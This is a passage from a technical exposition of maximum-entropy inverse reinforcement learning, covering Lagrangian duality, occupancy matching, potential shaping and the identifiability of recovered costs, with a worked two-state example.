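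The one-variable example also had only one feasible point, but its multiplier was $-2$ for the objective $x^2$ and would be $-4$ for $2x^2$. Similarly, the entropy objective cannot change the solution of the matching problem, but it determines which multipliers lead to that solution.

There is one equality constraint for each state-action pair, and so one multiplier $c(s,a)$. The Lagrangian is

$$\bar L(\rho,c) = -\bar H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

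Minimising it over $\mathcal{D}$ gives the dual function. Because every occupancy measure belongs to a policy, the minimum can run over policies instead:

$$g(c)=\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\bar L(\rho,c)=\Big(\min_\pi\,-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

The right-hand side is the objective of the inference step. Inverse reinforcement learning maximises this objective over $c$, so it solves the dual problem, and the recovered cost $\tilde c$ is a dual optimum.

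Once $\tilde c$ is fixed, the expert's expected cost is a constant, so dropping it from the Lagrangian does not change which policy is best. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ therefore minimises the Lagrangian at the dual optimum.

Ho and Ermon use the flow constraints to define the domain $\mathcal{D}$, so these constraints have no multipliers and the inner problem is a full reinforcement learning problem. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with large populations of interacting agents, assigns multipliers to the flow constraints as well. Its inner optimisation then ranges over all probability distributions on state-action pairs, and the optimal value is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

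### Why the expert's occupancy is the only minimiser

At $\rho=\rho_E$ every penalty term is zero, so $\bar L(\rho_E,c)=-\bar H(\rho_E)$ for every cost $c$. By weak duality, $g(c)$ never exceeds this value. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Lagrange duality* prove weak duality for general problems.

Strong duality says that the best value of $g$ equals this bound. Ho and Ermon infer it from the convexity of $\mathcal{D}$ and $-\bar H$. Convexity is not enough for every problem, but here $\mathcal{D}$ is also closed and bounded, and Sion's minimax theorem then allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

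$$\sup_c\,\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\bar L(\rho,c)=\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\,\sup_c\,\bar L(\rho,c).$$

The symbol sup is the least upper bound, which a finite cost may or may not attain. The left side is the best dual value. On the right, the cost is chosen after $\rho$. If $\rho$ exceeds $\rho_E$ at some state-action pair, a large positive cost there makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily large, and if $\rho$ falls short, a large negative cost does the same. Only $\rho=\rho_E$ keeps the value finite, so the right side is $-\bar H(\rho_E)$, the primal value.

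At the recovered cost, then,

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\bar L(\rho,\tilde c)=-\bar H(\rho_E)=\bar L(\rho_E,\tilde c).$$

The first equality holds because $\tilde c$ attains the best dual value, and the second because the penalty terms are zero at $\rho_E$. So the expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$ minimises the Lagrangian at $\tilde c$. Since no other cost raises the Lagrangian at $\rho_E$, the pair $(\rho_E,\tilde c)$ is a saddle point. Inverse reinforcement learning finds $\tilde c$, and reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ finds $\rho_E$.

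The only minimiser of $\bar L(\cdot,\tilde c)$ is $\rho_E$, although strong duality alone does not guarantee this. The function is $-\bar H$ plus linear and constant terms, so it is strictly convex on $\mathcal{D}$. If some $\rho'\neq\rho_E$ also minimised it, the function's value at their midpoint would be below the minimum, which is impossible. Every policy that the training step can return therefore has occupancy measure $\rho_E$ and the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits.

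### Duality without entropy

Kamoutsi and colleagues use linear programs without an entropy term to analyse learning from demonstrations. They show that if the expert is optimal for the true cost, then its occupancy measure, the true cost weights and the optimal value function form a saddle point of their Lagrangian. Other policies may also be optimal for that cost.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in a small example how the missing uniqueness affects the result. An agent has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, and may choose the second action with probability at most 3/4. The best permitted policy chooses it with probability exactly 3/4 and has value 3/4. If $\mu$ is the probability of the second action and $\xi\ge 0$ is the price on exceeding the limit, the Lagrangian is

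$$\mu+\xi\left(\tfrac34-\mu\right)=(1-\xi)\mu+\tfrac34\xi.$$

The agent maximises here, so the dual function is the maximum of the Lagrangian over $\mu$, which is $1-\xi/4$ for $\xi\le1$ and $3\xi/4$ above that. Its minimum is 3/4, at $\xi=1$. Strong duality holds and the dual optimum is unique. But at $\xi=1$ both actions have a net reward of zero, so every policy maximises the net reward, including one that always takes the second action and breaks the limit.

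Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form have the same unique solution when the penalty on the agent's choices is strictly convex.

### The gradient of the dual function

The uniqueness of the minimiser also makes the dual function differentiable. Let $\rho_c$ be the occupancy measure that minimises the Lagrangian at cost $c$. At another cost $c'$, $\rho_c$ may no longer be the best choice, so

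$$g(c')\le\bar L(\rho_c,c')=g(c)+\sum_{s,a}\big(c'(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)\big(\rho_c(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

Exchanging the roles of $c$ and $c'$ gives a lower bound of the same form:

$$g(c')\ge g(c)+\sum_{s,a}\big(c'(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)\big(\rho_{c'}(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

As $c'$ approaches $c$, the minimiser $\rho_{c'}$ approaches $\rho_c$, because the Lagrangian is continuous, $\mathcal{D}$ is closed and bounded, and there is only one minimiser at $c$. The two bounds then agree to first order, so

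$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial c(s,a)}=\rho_c(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a).$$

Raising the cost of a pair increases the dual function if the induced policy visits that pair more often than the expert does, and decreases it if the policy visits the pair less often. At a dual optimum every partial derivative is zero, so the two occupancy measures are equal. Conversely, if the occupancy measures are equal, the gradient is zero and the cost is a dual optimum, because the dual function is concave. It is concave because it is the minimum over $\rho$ of the Lagrangian, which is affine in $c$ (linear plus a constant) for each fixed $\rho$.

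When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the gradient with respect to the weights is a difference in expected feature totals. Gleave and Toyer derive this result using rewards instead of costs.

The same gradient appears in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward while keeping other totals, such as a network's connectivity rate, above set thresholds. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivative of the dual function with respect to each multiplier is the policy's total minus the threshold. The paper adds entropy because, without it, several policies can be optimal at the same multiplier, and the dual function may have no gradient there.

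### The two-state example worked through

Suppose each step in A costs $K$ and each step in B costs nothing, whichever action the agent takes. The dual function then depends on a single number, and the soft recursion from the first section gives it exactly. Each action leads to a known next state, so with $\gamma=0.5$

$$V(A)=K+V(B),\qquad V(B)=-\log\big(e^{-V(A)/2}+e^{-V(B)/2}\big).$$

The first equation holds because the agent has the same two options in either state and only the immediate cost differs. Substituting it into the second gives

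$$V(B)=\tfrac12V(B)-\log\big(1+e^{-K/2}\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(B)=-2\log\big(1+e^{-K/2}\big).$$

Every run starts in A, so the inner minimum of the dual function is $V(A)$. The expert makes 1.25 discounted visits to A, and its expected cost is $1.25K$. Subtracting this from $V(A)$ and simplifying gives

$$g(K)=0.75K-2\log\big(1+e^{K/2}\big).$$

The induced policy moves to B with the same probability from either state:

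$$p=\frac{e^{-V(B)/2}}{e^{-V(A)/2}+e^{-V(B)/2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-K/2}}.$$

The policy's occupancy of A is $2-p$. The start contributes 1, and the later steps contribute $1-p$ because their discounted weights also sum to 1. By the gradient formula, $g'(K)$ should be this occupancy minus the expert's 1.25, which is $0.75-p$. Differentiating $g$ directly gives the same expression.

| $K$ | Probability of moving to B | Occupancy of A | $g'(K)$ | $g(K)$ |
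|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.250 | −1.3863 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1.378 | 0.128 | −1.1982 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 1.269 | 0.019 | −1.1265 |
| 2.197 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 0 | −1.1247 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 1.182 | −0.068 | −1.1528 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 1.119 | −0.131 | −1.2539 |

At $K=0$ the induced policy gives both actions equal probability and spends more time in A than the expert does. Raising the cost of A shifts the policy towards B, and beyond the maximum it spends less time in A than the expert does. The derivative is zero when $e^{-K/2}=1/3$, at $K=2\log3=\log9\approx2.197$. There the induced policy matches the expert's, switching with probability 3/4 in A and staying with probability 3/4 in B.

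The maximum value is $0.75\log 9-2\log 4\approx-1.1247$, which is exactly the negative of the expert's causal entropy. By weak duality, no cost gives a higher value, so $K=\log 9$ is a dual optimum among all cost functions on the four state-action pairs, even though the search covered only one family of them. Other costs induce the same policy, so the optimum is not unique.

The equality of the two values is a stronger check than the zero derivative. The policy from an earlier example that switches in A with probability 0.6 and never leaves B has the same state occupancies as the expert. If it were the expert, $g(K)$ would be the same function, because these costs depend only on the state. The best $K$ would still be $\log 9$, and the induced policy would still leave B a quarter of the time. But minus the new expert's causal entropy is $-0.8413$, which is above the dual value of $-1.1247$,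 so $\log 9$ is not a dual optimum for this expert. The derivative with respect to $K$ is still zero because it is the sum of the partial derivatives for the two pairs in A, which can cancel even when the occupancies of those pairs do not match.

Without entropy, the dual function in the original example is $\min(0.75K,\,-0.25K)$. For positive $K$ the best policy leaves A at once, and for negative $K$ it never leaves. The maximum is 0, at $K=0$, where the function has a corner and every policy is optimal. Adding entropy smooths the corner and moves the maximum to a cost at which only the expert's behaviour is optimal.

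### The gap between the primal and dual values

Away from the dual optimum, the difference between the two values has a direct meaning. Let $\pi_c$ be the policy that the soft recursion gives for cost $c$. Its definition gives

$$-\log\pi_c(a|s)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

Multiply both sides by the occupancy $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ of any policy $\pi$ and sum over all pairs. By the flow constraints, the terms in $V$ cancel except for $-\sum_sp_0(s)V(s)$. Subtracting the entropy of $\pi$ and rearranging gives

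$$-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_sp_0(s)V(s)+\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_c(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_ip_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. The first term on the right is the lowest value any policy can reach, so a policy's excess over it is the average divergence of its action distribution from that of $\pi_c$, weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

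Setting $\pi=\pi_E$ and subtracting the expert's expected cost from both sides gives the gap at any cost:

$$-H(\pi_E)-g(c)=\sum_s\rho_{\pi_E}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_c(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The left side is the gap between the primal value and the dual value, the first minus the second. It is zero exactly when the induced policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert in every state the expert visits. This proves the matching result again without a minimax theorem, provided some cost makes the gap zero. At $K=0$ in the example, the gap is $1.3863-1.1247=0.2616$, which is twice the divergence of the expert's probabilities (3/4, 1/4) from (1/2, 1/2).

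The entropy terms in the last equation cancel, leaving

$$g(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\pi_c(a|s).$$

So the dual function is also the expected discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the induced policy. Behavioural cloning maximises a similar quantity, usually without discounting, but optimises the policy directly instead of through a cost. Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for tasks of finite length, where gradient ascent on this likelihood moves in the same direction as their dual method. They note that the derivation requires the demonstrations to follow the environment's transition probabilities, which a finite sample does only approximately.

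The formula for the gap also shows how much accuracy the inference step needs. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared L1 distance between two distributions is at most twice their divergence. Combining this with the flow constraints shows that if a cost comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best dual value, then

$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_c(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

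At $K=2$ in the example, the dual value is about 0.0019 below its maximum. The bound on the L1 distance is 0.17, and the actual distance is about 0.08. The bound weakens quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because small differences in action choices can then build up over many steps. Such guarantees depend on strong convexity, which requires a function to curve by at least a fixed amount everywhere. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the strong convexity of negative causal entropy to study environments that change in response to the agent's policy.

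## What the recovered cost says, and why it is not unique

The gap between the primal and dual values closes exactly when the induced policy matches the expert's. To find a dual optimum, it is therefore enough to find a cost whose induced policy is the expert policy. If the expert gives every action positive probability in every state, one such cost can be written down at once:

$$c_E(s,a)=-\log\pi_E(a|s).$$

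An action that the expert takes half the time costs 0.69, and one that it takes once in a hundred times costs 4.6. To check that this log-policy cost works, try $V=0$ in the soft recursion. Then $Q=c_E$, and

$$V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-c_E(s,a)}=-\log\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)=-\log 1=0.$$

So $V=0$ solves the recursion, and it is the only solution when $\gamma<1$. The induced policy is $e^{V-Q}=\pi_E$. Since $V$ is zero everywhere, all states are equally good, and training amounts to reading the action probabilities off the cost table.

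In the two-state example, the log-policy cost is $\log4\approx1.386$ for the rare action in each state (staying in A, switching in B) and $\log\frac43\approx0.288$ for the common one. The expert's expected cost is $0.5\times1.386+1.5\times0.288=1.1247$. The inner minimum of the dual function is $V(A)=0$, so the dual value is $-1.1247$, the same value as under the cost of $\log9$ per step in A.

### Potential shaping

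These two optima look unrelated, but potential shaping turns one into the other. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and set

$$c'(s,a)=c(s,a)+h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

Along a run, the amount subtracted at one step cancels, on average, the $h$ added at the next, leaving only the $h$ of the start state. Every policy's expected cost, including the expert's, therefore changes by the same amount, $\sum_s p_0(s)h(s)$, so the Lagrangian does not change. In the soft recursion, $V$ and $Q$ both rise by $h(s)$, which leaves $e^{V-Q}$ unchanged.

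Shaping also generates all the dual optima, provided the expert visits every state. If $c$ is a dual optimum, its induced policy is $\pi_E$, and rearranging the formula for that policy gives

$$c(s,a)=-\log\pi_E(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

So $c$ is the log-policy cost shaped by its own soft value function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the equivalent result for rewards, that for any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of value function, exactly one reward produces both. As they explain, a reward table has $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ entries but the policy supplies only $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

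States that the expert never visits leave the cost even less determined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for finite-length tasks with very general state and action spaces, two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes that the optimal policy encounters with probability zero.

In the example, take $h(A)=\log9\approx2.197$ and $h(B)=0$.

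| State and action | Log-policy cost | Add $h(s)$ | Subtract half of next $h$ | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1.386 | 2.197 | 1.099 | 2.485 |
| A, switch | 0.288 | 2.197 | 0 | 2.485 |
| B, stay | 0.288 | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |
| B, switch | 1.386 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.288 |

The result is the state cost, $\log9$ in A and 0 in B, plus a constant of $\log\frac43$. Adding a constant does not change how policies compare, and is itself a form of shaping with the same $h$ in every state. Using $h(A)=1.622$ and $h(B)=-0.575$ instead removes the constant. These are the soft values of the two states under the state cost.

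### The same policy in training, different policies afterwards

Suppose someone rewires the controls so that the action labelled "stay" now moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it where it is. Training a separate new policy on each cost in the rewired environment shows how much the two costs differ.

Under the log-policy cost, $V=0$ still solves the recursion because the calculation doesn't use the transitions. The new policy therefore keeps the old action probabilities. In A it chooses "switch" with probability 3/4, which now keeps it in A, and in B it chooses "stay" with probability 3/4, which now takes it to A. It makes 1.75 discounted visits to A, compared with the expert's 1.25. Under the state cost, the new policy swaps the probabilities of the two actions in each state. It still goes to B with probability 3/4 from either state, so it still makes 1.25 discounted visits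 to A.

The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either prediction. The expert would adapt to the new wiring if they dislike being in A, but not if they find one control easier to press in each state. If the state cost is the true one, the policy trained on the log-policy cost has an expected cost $0.5\log9\approx1.10$ higher than the policy trained on the state cost, and no more entropy.

The two costs give different optimal policies under the new transitions because the shaping term that links them was computed from the old ones. Cao and colleagues contrast this with the original shaping theorem of Andrew Ng and colleagues from 1999, in which the reward may also depend on the next state. Such shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment because the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A table $c(s,a)$ can store only the average of that term over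 next states, and the average is out of date once the transitions change.

### Maximum likelihood and behavioural cloning

As the previous section showed, maximising the dual function means searching for the cost whose induced policy makes the expert's actions most likely. Every policy with positive probabilities is the induced policy of its own log-policy cost, so a search over all costs is a search over all such policies. Behavioural cloning also maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions over this set, though usually without the discounting. This difference doesn't matter when the expert's behaviour is known exactly, because $\pi_E(\cdot|s)$ maximises the likelihood in each state separately, whatever the state's weight. With the exact expert occupancy and unrestricted costs, inferring a cost and training on it therefore returns the same policy as cloning the expert directly.

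Restricting the costs breaks this equivalence. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that maximum likelihood over the weights is the Lagrangian dual of maximising causal entropy subject to matching the expert's feature totals, and that strong duality holds. (Their theorem equates the best log-likelihood with the entropy; under their definitions one is minus the other.)

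The expert from the previous section never leaves B. With costs that depend only on the state, the best induced policy still leaves B a quarter of the time, whereas cloning would return the expert's actual probabilities.

### What narrows the set of costs

Watching the same expert in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward remains ambiguous if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second changes the reward table in the same way. For the original and rewired controls, this gives four equations in the four unknown potential values, and the only solutions have all four equal. An observer who sees the expert go to B three times out of four under both wirings can therefore rule out the log-policy cost and recover the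 state cost up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors in one environment, are enough in general. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the example would go to B with probability 0.88 under the state cost. Under the log-policy cost, the probability would stay at 3/4 for any discount factor.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts, to rewards built from features and to approximately known transitions. It also proves that exogenous variables, which change independently of the agent's actions, can prevent identification. For example, a cost that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the expert's actions don't reveal it. Observing an expert in another environment with the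 same weather pattern doesn't help.

How precisely a learner must know the cost depends on where the learner will use it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that recovered rewards lead to the right policies under all transition laws close to the original one, combined with any limits on the agent's behaviour, only if they equal the true reward up to a constant. This holds however small the neighbourhood of transition laws. With more than one state and no restriction on the rewards, the learner can't recover the reward this precisely, because shaping can change it by more than a constant without changing which policies are optimal under the original transition law.

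One remedy is to allow only rewards built from chosen features. If the features are independent of the shaping directions, the true reward is the only one left. Comparing matrix ranks tests this independence. In the example, costs of the form "$K$ per step in A, nothing in B" pass the test, so $K=\log9$ is the unique answer under this restriction. The true cost must have the chosen form, though, and the cost for the expert who finds one control easier to press does not.

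A limit on the expert that the learner doesn't know about can also distort the recovered cost. In another of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, two actions have rewards 0 and 2, and a safety rule allows the second action at most 3/4 of the time. The entropy-regularised expert chooses it exactly 3/4 of the time. A learner unaware of the rule infers a reward difference of $\log3\approx1.10$ and predicts that lifting the rule would change nothing. Without the rule, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time.

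Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, where people's choices over time depend on a reward plus random taste shocks. With a standard distribution for the shocks, these models make the same predictions as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Economists usually assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is already known, as Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) explain in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. This fixes one number per state, which is exactly how many shaping leaves free, and the policy then determines every other reward in the states the expert visits.

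Anchoring gives a unique cost even when the anchor is wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes that staying has zero cost in both states of the example. The only cost that fits the expert is then $-\log9$ for switching in A and $+\log9$ for switching in B. This cost induces the expert's policy under the original transitions, but under the new transitions the soft-recursion policy goes to B with probability only 1/28. The log-policy cost gave 1/4 and the state cost 3/4, although all three costs fit the demonstrations perfectly.

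Kang and colleagues test their method on a classic problem in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Keeping an engine costs between 1 and 10, depending on its mileage, and replacing it costs 5. From 50 trajectories, their neural network estimates the cost of keeping an engine at the highest mileage at 13.7, but the true value is 10. The data contain no instance of that choice, so the anchor cannot help. Two methods that assume, correctly, that the cost rises in proportion to mileage give 9.6 and 9.7.

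If the learner can choose where to observe the expert, some environments are more useful than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures an environment's usefulness by the curvature of its optimal value as the reward changes. High curvature in a direction means that the expert's behaviour responds strongly when the reward changes in that direction. The curvature is zero along shaping directions, so no amount of data from that environment can distinguish rewards that differ only along them.

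Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment expected to give the most new information. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that after $n$ rounds the worst loss from using the learned reward in any available environment is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

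### Does occupancy matching give a consistent Q-function?

Kang and colleagues also object to occupancy matching itself. They argue that the Q-function it yields may violate the Bellman equation, and that the reward can't validly be computed from a Q-function that does. They fix one cost and one starting state-action pair, and leave out entropy. The Bellman error at a pair is the immediate cost plus the discounted Q-value of the expert's next choice, minus the Q-value of the pair itself. Their lemma shows that the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected costs is an average of the learner's Bellman errors over the expert's visits. The expected costs can therefore be equal even when individual errors are nonzero, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

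Such cancellation does occur. Let each step in A cost 1, and let the learner switch in A with probability 0.6 and never leave B. If both agents begin by staying in A, the expert and the learner each have an expected discounted cost of 1.625. The learner's Bellman errors are $-0.047$ for staying in A and for switching in B, and $+0.078$ for the other two state-action pairs. Their average over the expert's visits is zero.

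This learner has matched only one expected cost from one starting pair, not the expert's occupancy measure. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure has the expert's action probabilities in every visited state. If the expert takes every action, it also visits every state that can follow, so the learner's Q-function equals the expert's at every pair in the visited states and each error is separately zero. The lemma leads to the same conclusion when the expected costs agree from every starting pair, because the two Q-functions are then identical. The objection therefore applies when a learner matches only approximately, or only under a few costs, but not to exact matching under these conditions.

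A different version of the objection holds. The Q-function from the training step satisfies the soft recursion for the recovered cost, but not necessarily for the expert's actual cost. For staying in A, $Q$ is 1.386 under the log-policy cost and 3.008 under the state cost. Zeng and colleagues make a related criticism of IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function directly and derives the reward from it. They point out that its approximate Q-function does not strictly satisfy the soft recursion and depends heavily on the environment, which makes the reward hard to transfer.

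### Feasible sets and imperfect experts

All these results use the expert's randomness as information about its costs. If the expert chooses one action three times as often as another, then under the model their $Q$ values differ by $\log3$. Other work looks only for costs that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal without an entropy bonus, and does not infer differences in $Q$ values from how often the expert chooses each action.

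Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, derive this set from linear programming duality. In the notation used here, a cost belongs to it if, for some function $u$ of the state,

$$c(s,a)=u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)u(s')+m(s,a),$$

where $m$ is never negative and is zero at every pair the expert uses. The first two terms are potential shaping. The extra cost $m$ of unused actions takes the place of $-\log\pi_E$. An expert who uses every action in every state, as in the example, forces $m$ to be zero everywhere, and then all policies have the same expected cost. To choose among the feasible costs, Junca and Leiva look for one close to a prior belief about the true cost. They also relax the conditions so that the expert need not be optimal.

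*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. Each has a declared limit $\varepsilon$ on how far its expected reward can fall below the best possible. This limit imposes a linear constraint on the reward, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraint. Kim and colleagues scale occupancies to sum to 1 and require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

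Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let $\delta$ be the reward in A minus the reward in B. The expert of the running example spends 0.625 of its discounted time in A, where the possible range is 0.5 to 1. The expert's shortfall is therefore $0.125|\delta|$ if B is better and $0.375\,\delta$ if A is better. A declared limit of 1/16 on the shortfall allows every reward that favours B but rules out any $\delta$ above 1/6. Adding a second demonstrator who goes to B with probability 0.9, with a limit of 1/40, lowers the largest allowed $\delta$ to 1/18.

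Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues show that it strictly shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its declared limit, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. They also give two bounds on how suboptimal a truly optimal policy could look under any reward in the set. The first is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal occupancy measure and has a small declared limit. The second is small if the demonstrators' constraints together exclude every reward under which the optimal policy would do badly, even if no demonstrator is near the optimum.

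For some constructed data, the first bound is arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy estimator and one based on ranking the demonstrators both keep a fixed error. The maximum-entropy estimator tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

The guarantees depend on the declared limits. Setting the first demonstrator's limit to zero, which declares it optimal, would leave only $\delta=0$ in the small case and exclude the true reward if the expert prefers B. Limits that are too high exclude very few rewards. Even with correct limits, a reward that is the same for every pair always remains in the set, because every policy is optimal for it. A solver may return that reward unless further criteria rule it out.

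## The conditions the argument needs, and what fails without each

The entropy term ensures that no cost function makes every policy optimal. The matching result also needs conditions on the expert, the estimate of its occupancies, the policies available to the learner and the environment.

### Without entropy, an empty cost is always optimal

If we drop the entropy from both steps, the dual function becomes

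$$g_0(c)=\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

Setting $\rho=\rho_E$ makes the Lagrangian zero, so the dual function $g_0$ is never positive, and the zero cost attains its maximum. Strong duality therefore holds and a dual optimum exists for every expert. But at zero cost the Lagrangian is zero for every occupancy measure, so the training step may return any policy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out. The proof fails at its last step, which used strict convexity to rule out a second minimiser.

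Other dual optima exist, namely all the costs under which the expert's expected cost is as low as possible. If the expert takes every action with positive probability and reaches every state, however, these costs are just as empty, as Junca and Leiva's formula for the feasible costs implied. For a direct proof, let $c$ be a dual optimum and $\rho$ any occupancy measure. Draw a line from $\rho$ to $\rho_E$ and continue a little beyond it:

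$$\rho_t=\rho_E+t(\rho_E-\rho),\qquad t>0.$$

The table $\rho_t=\rho_E+t\,(\rho_E-\rho)$ satisfies the flow equations because $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ do. Every entry of $\rho_E$ is positive, so for small $t>0$ the table has no negative entries and is therefore an occupancy measure. The expected cost $C$ is linear in the occupancy measure, so $C(\rho_t)=C(\rho_E)+t\,(C(\rho_E)-C(\rho))$. The expert is optimal, so $C(\rho_t)$ cannot be below $C(\rho_E)$, and hence $C(\rho)\le C(\rho_E)$. Optimality also gives $C(\rho_E)\le C(\rho)$, so every policy has the same expected cost as the expert.

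In the two-state example, let $\rho$ be the policy that never leaves A. With $t=5/27$, the extended line reaches the occupancies (0, 10/9, 2/3, 2/9), which belong to a policy that leaves A at once and switches in B a quarter of the time. If a cost function gave $\rho$ a higher cost than the expert, it would give this other policy a lower cost than the expert, so the expert would not be optimal.

A cost function can vary across states and actions and still fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose staying in A costs 1, switching in A costs 2, staying in B costs 0 and switching in B costs −1. Every policy then has an expected discounted cost of 2, because these costs are a potential shaping of the zero cost, with $h(A)=2$ and $h(B)=0$.

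Informative costs can exist when the expert is deterministic. If the expert always heads for B, a cost of 1 per step in A makes its behaviour the only optimal one. But the zero cost is still a dual optimum, and the procedure does not favour the informative cost over it.

Restricting the allowed costs can exclude the zero cost function. Kamoutsi and colleagues require the weights on their basis costs to sum to 1. They prove that when the expert is optimal for the true cost, the dual-optimal weights are exactly those that make the expert optimal. For a suboptimal expert, they prove only that every policy that solves the matching problem is optimal for the recovered cost. Policies that do not solve the matching problem can still be optimal for the recovered cost.

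### A deterministic expert has no finite cost

The entropy term removes these ties, but with it no finite cost induces a policy that avoids an action completely. The soft recursion gives each action the probability $e^{V-Q}$, which is positive whenever the cost is finite.

Take the expert that always heads for B, switching in A and staying in B. It makes one discounted visit to A and has zero causal entropy, so the primal value is 0. If each step in A costs $K$, the dual function is

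$$g(K)=V(A)-K=V(B)=-2\log\big(1+e^{-K/2}\big).$$

| $K$ | Probability of moving to B | $g(K)$ | L1 distance from the expert's occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7311 | −0.6265 | 1.076 |
| 5 | 0.9241 | −0.1578 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.9933 | −0.0134 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | −0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The dual value approaches 0 as $K$ grows but never reaches it. More complicated costs don't reach it either, because the gap between the primal and dual values is an average divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the induced policy's, and these probabilities always differ. Strong duality still holds, since the least upper bound of the dual function equals the primal value, but no cost attains that bound, so inverse reinforcement learning has no cost to return.

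Ho and Ermon's corollary assumes that inverse reinforcement learning has returned a cost. If there is no such cost, the corollary is only vacuously true. Their more general proposition, which allows a cost regulariser, equates the policies produced by inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning with the solution of a matching problem. With a constant regulariser and this expert, the expert solves the matching problem but the two steps produce no policy, so the equation fails as written. The proof uses a maximum over costs where the minimax theorem guarantees only a least upper bound.

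Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add the missing condition by assuming that the expert is optimal for some reward in the allowed class, with the regulariser included. Under this assumption and strict convexity, they prove that the two steps return only the expert's occupancy measure.

An approximate result holds for every expert. Mix a little randomness into the expert's policy by setting $\pi_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\pi_E+\varepsilon u$, where $u$ chooses all actions equally often. The cost $-\log\pi_\varepsilon$ induces $\pi_\varepsilon$, and since $\pi_\varepsilon\ge(1-\varepsilon)\pi_E$,

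$$-H(\pi_E)-g(-\log\pi_\varepsilon)\le\frac{-\log(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

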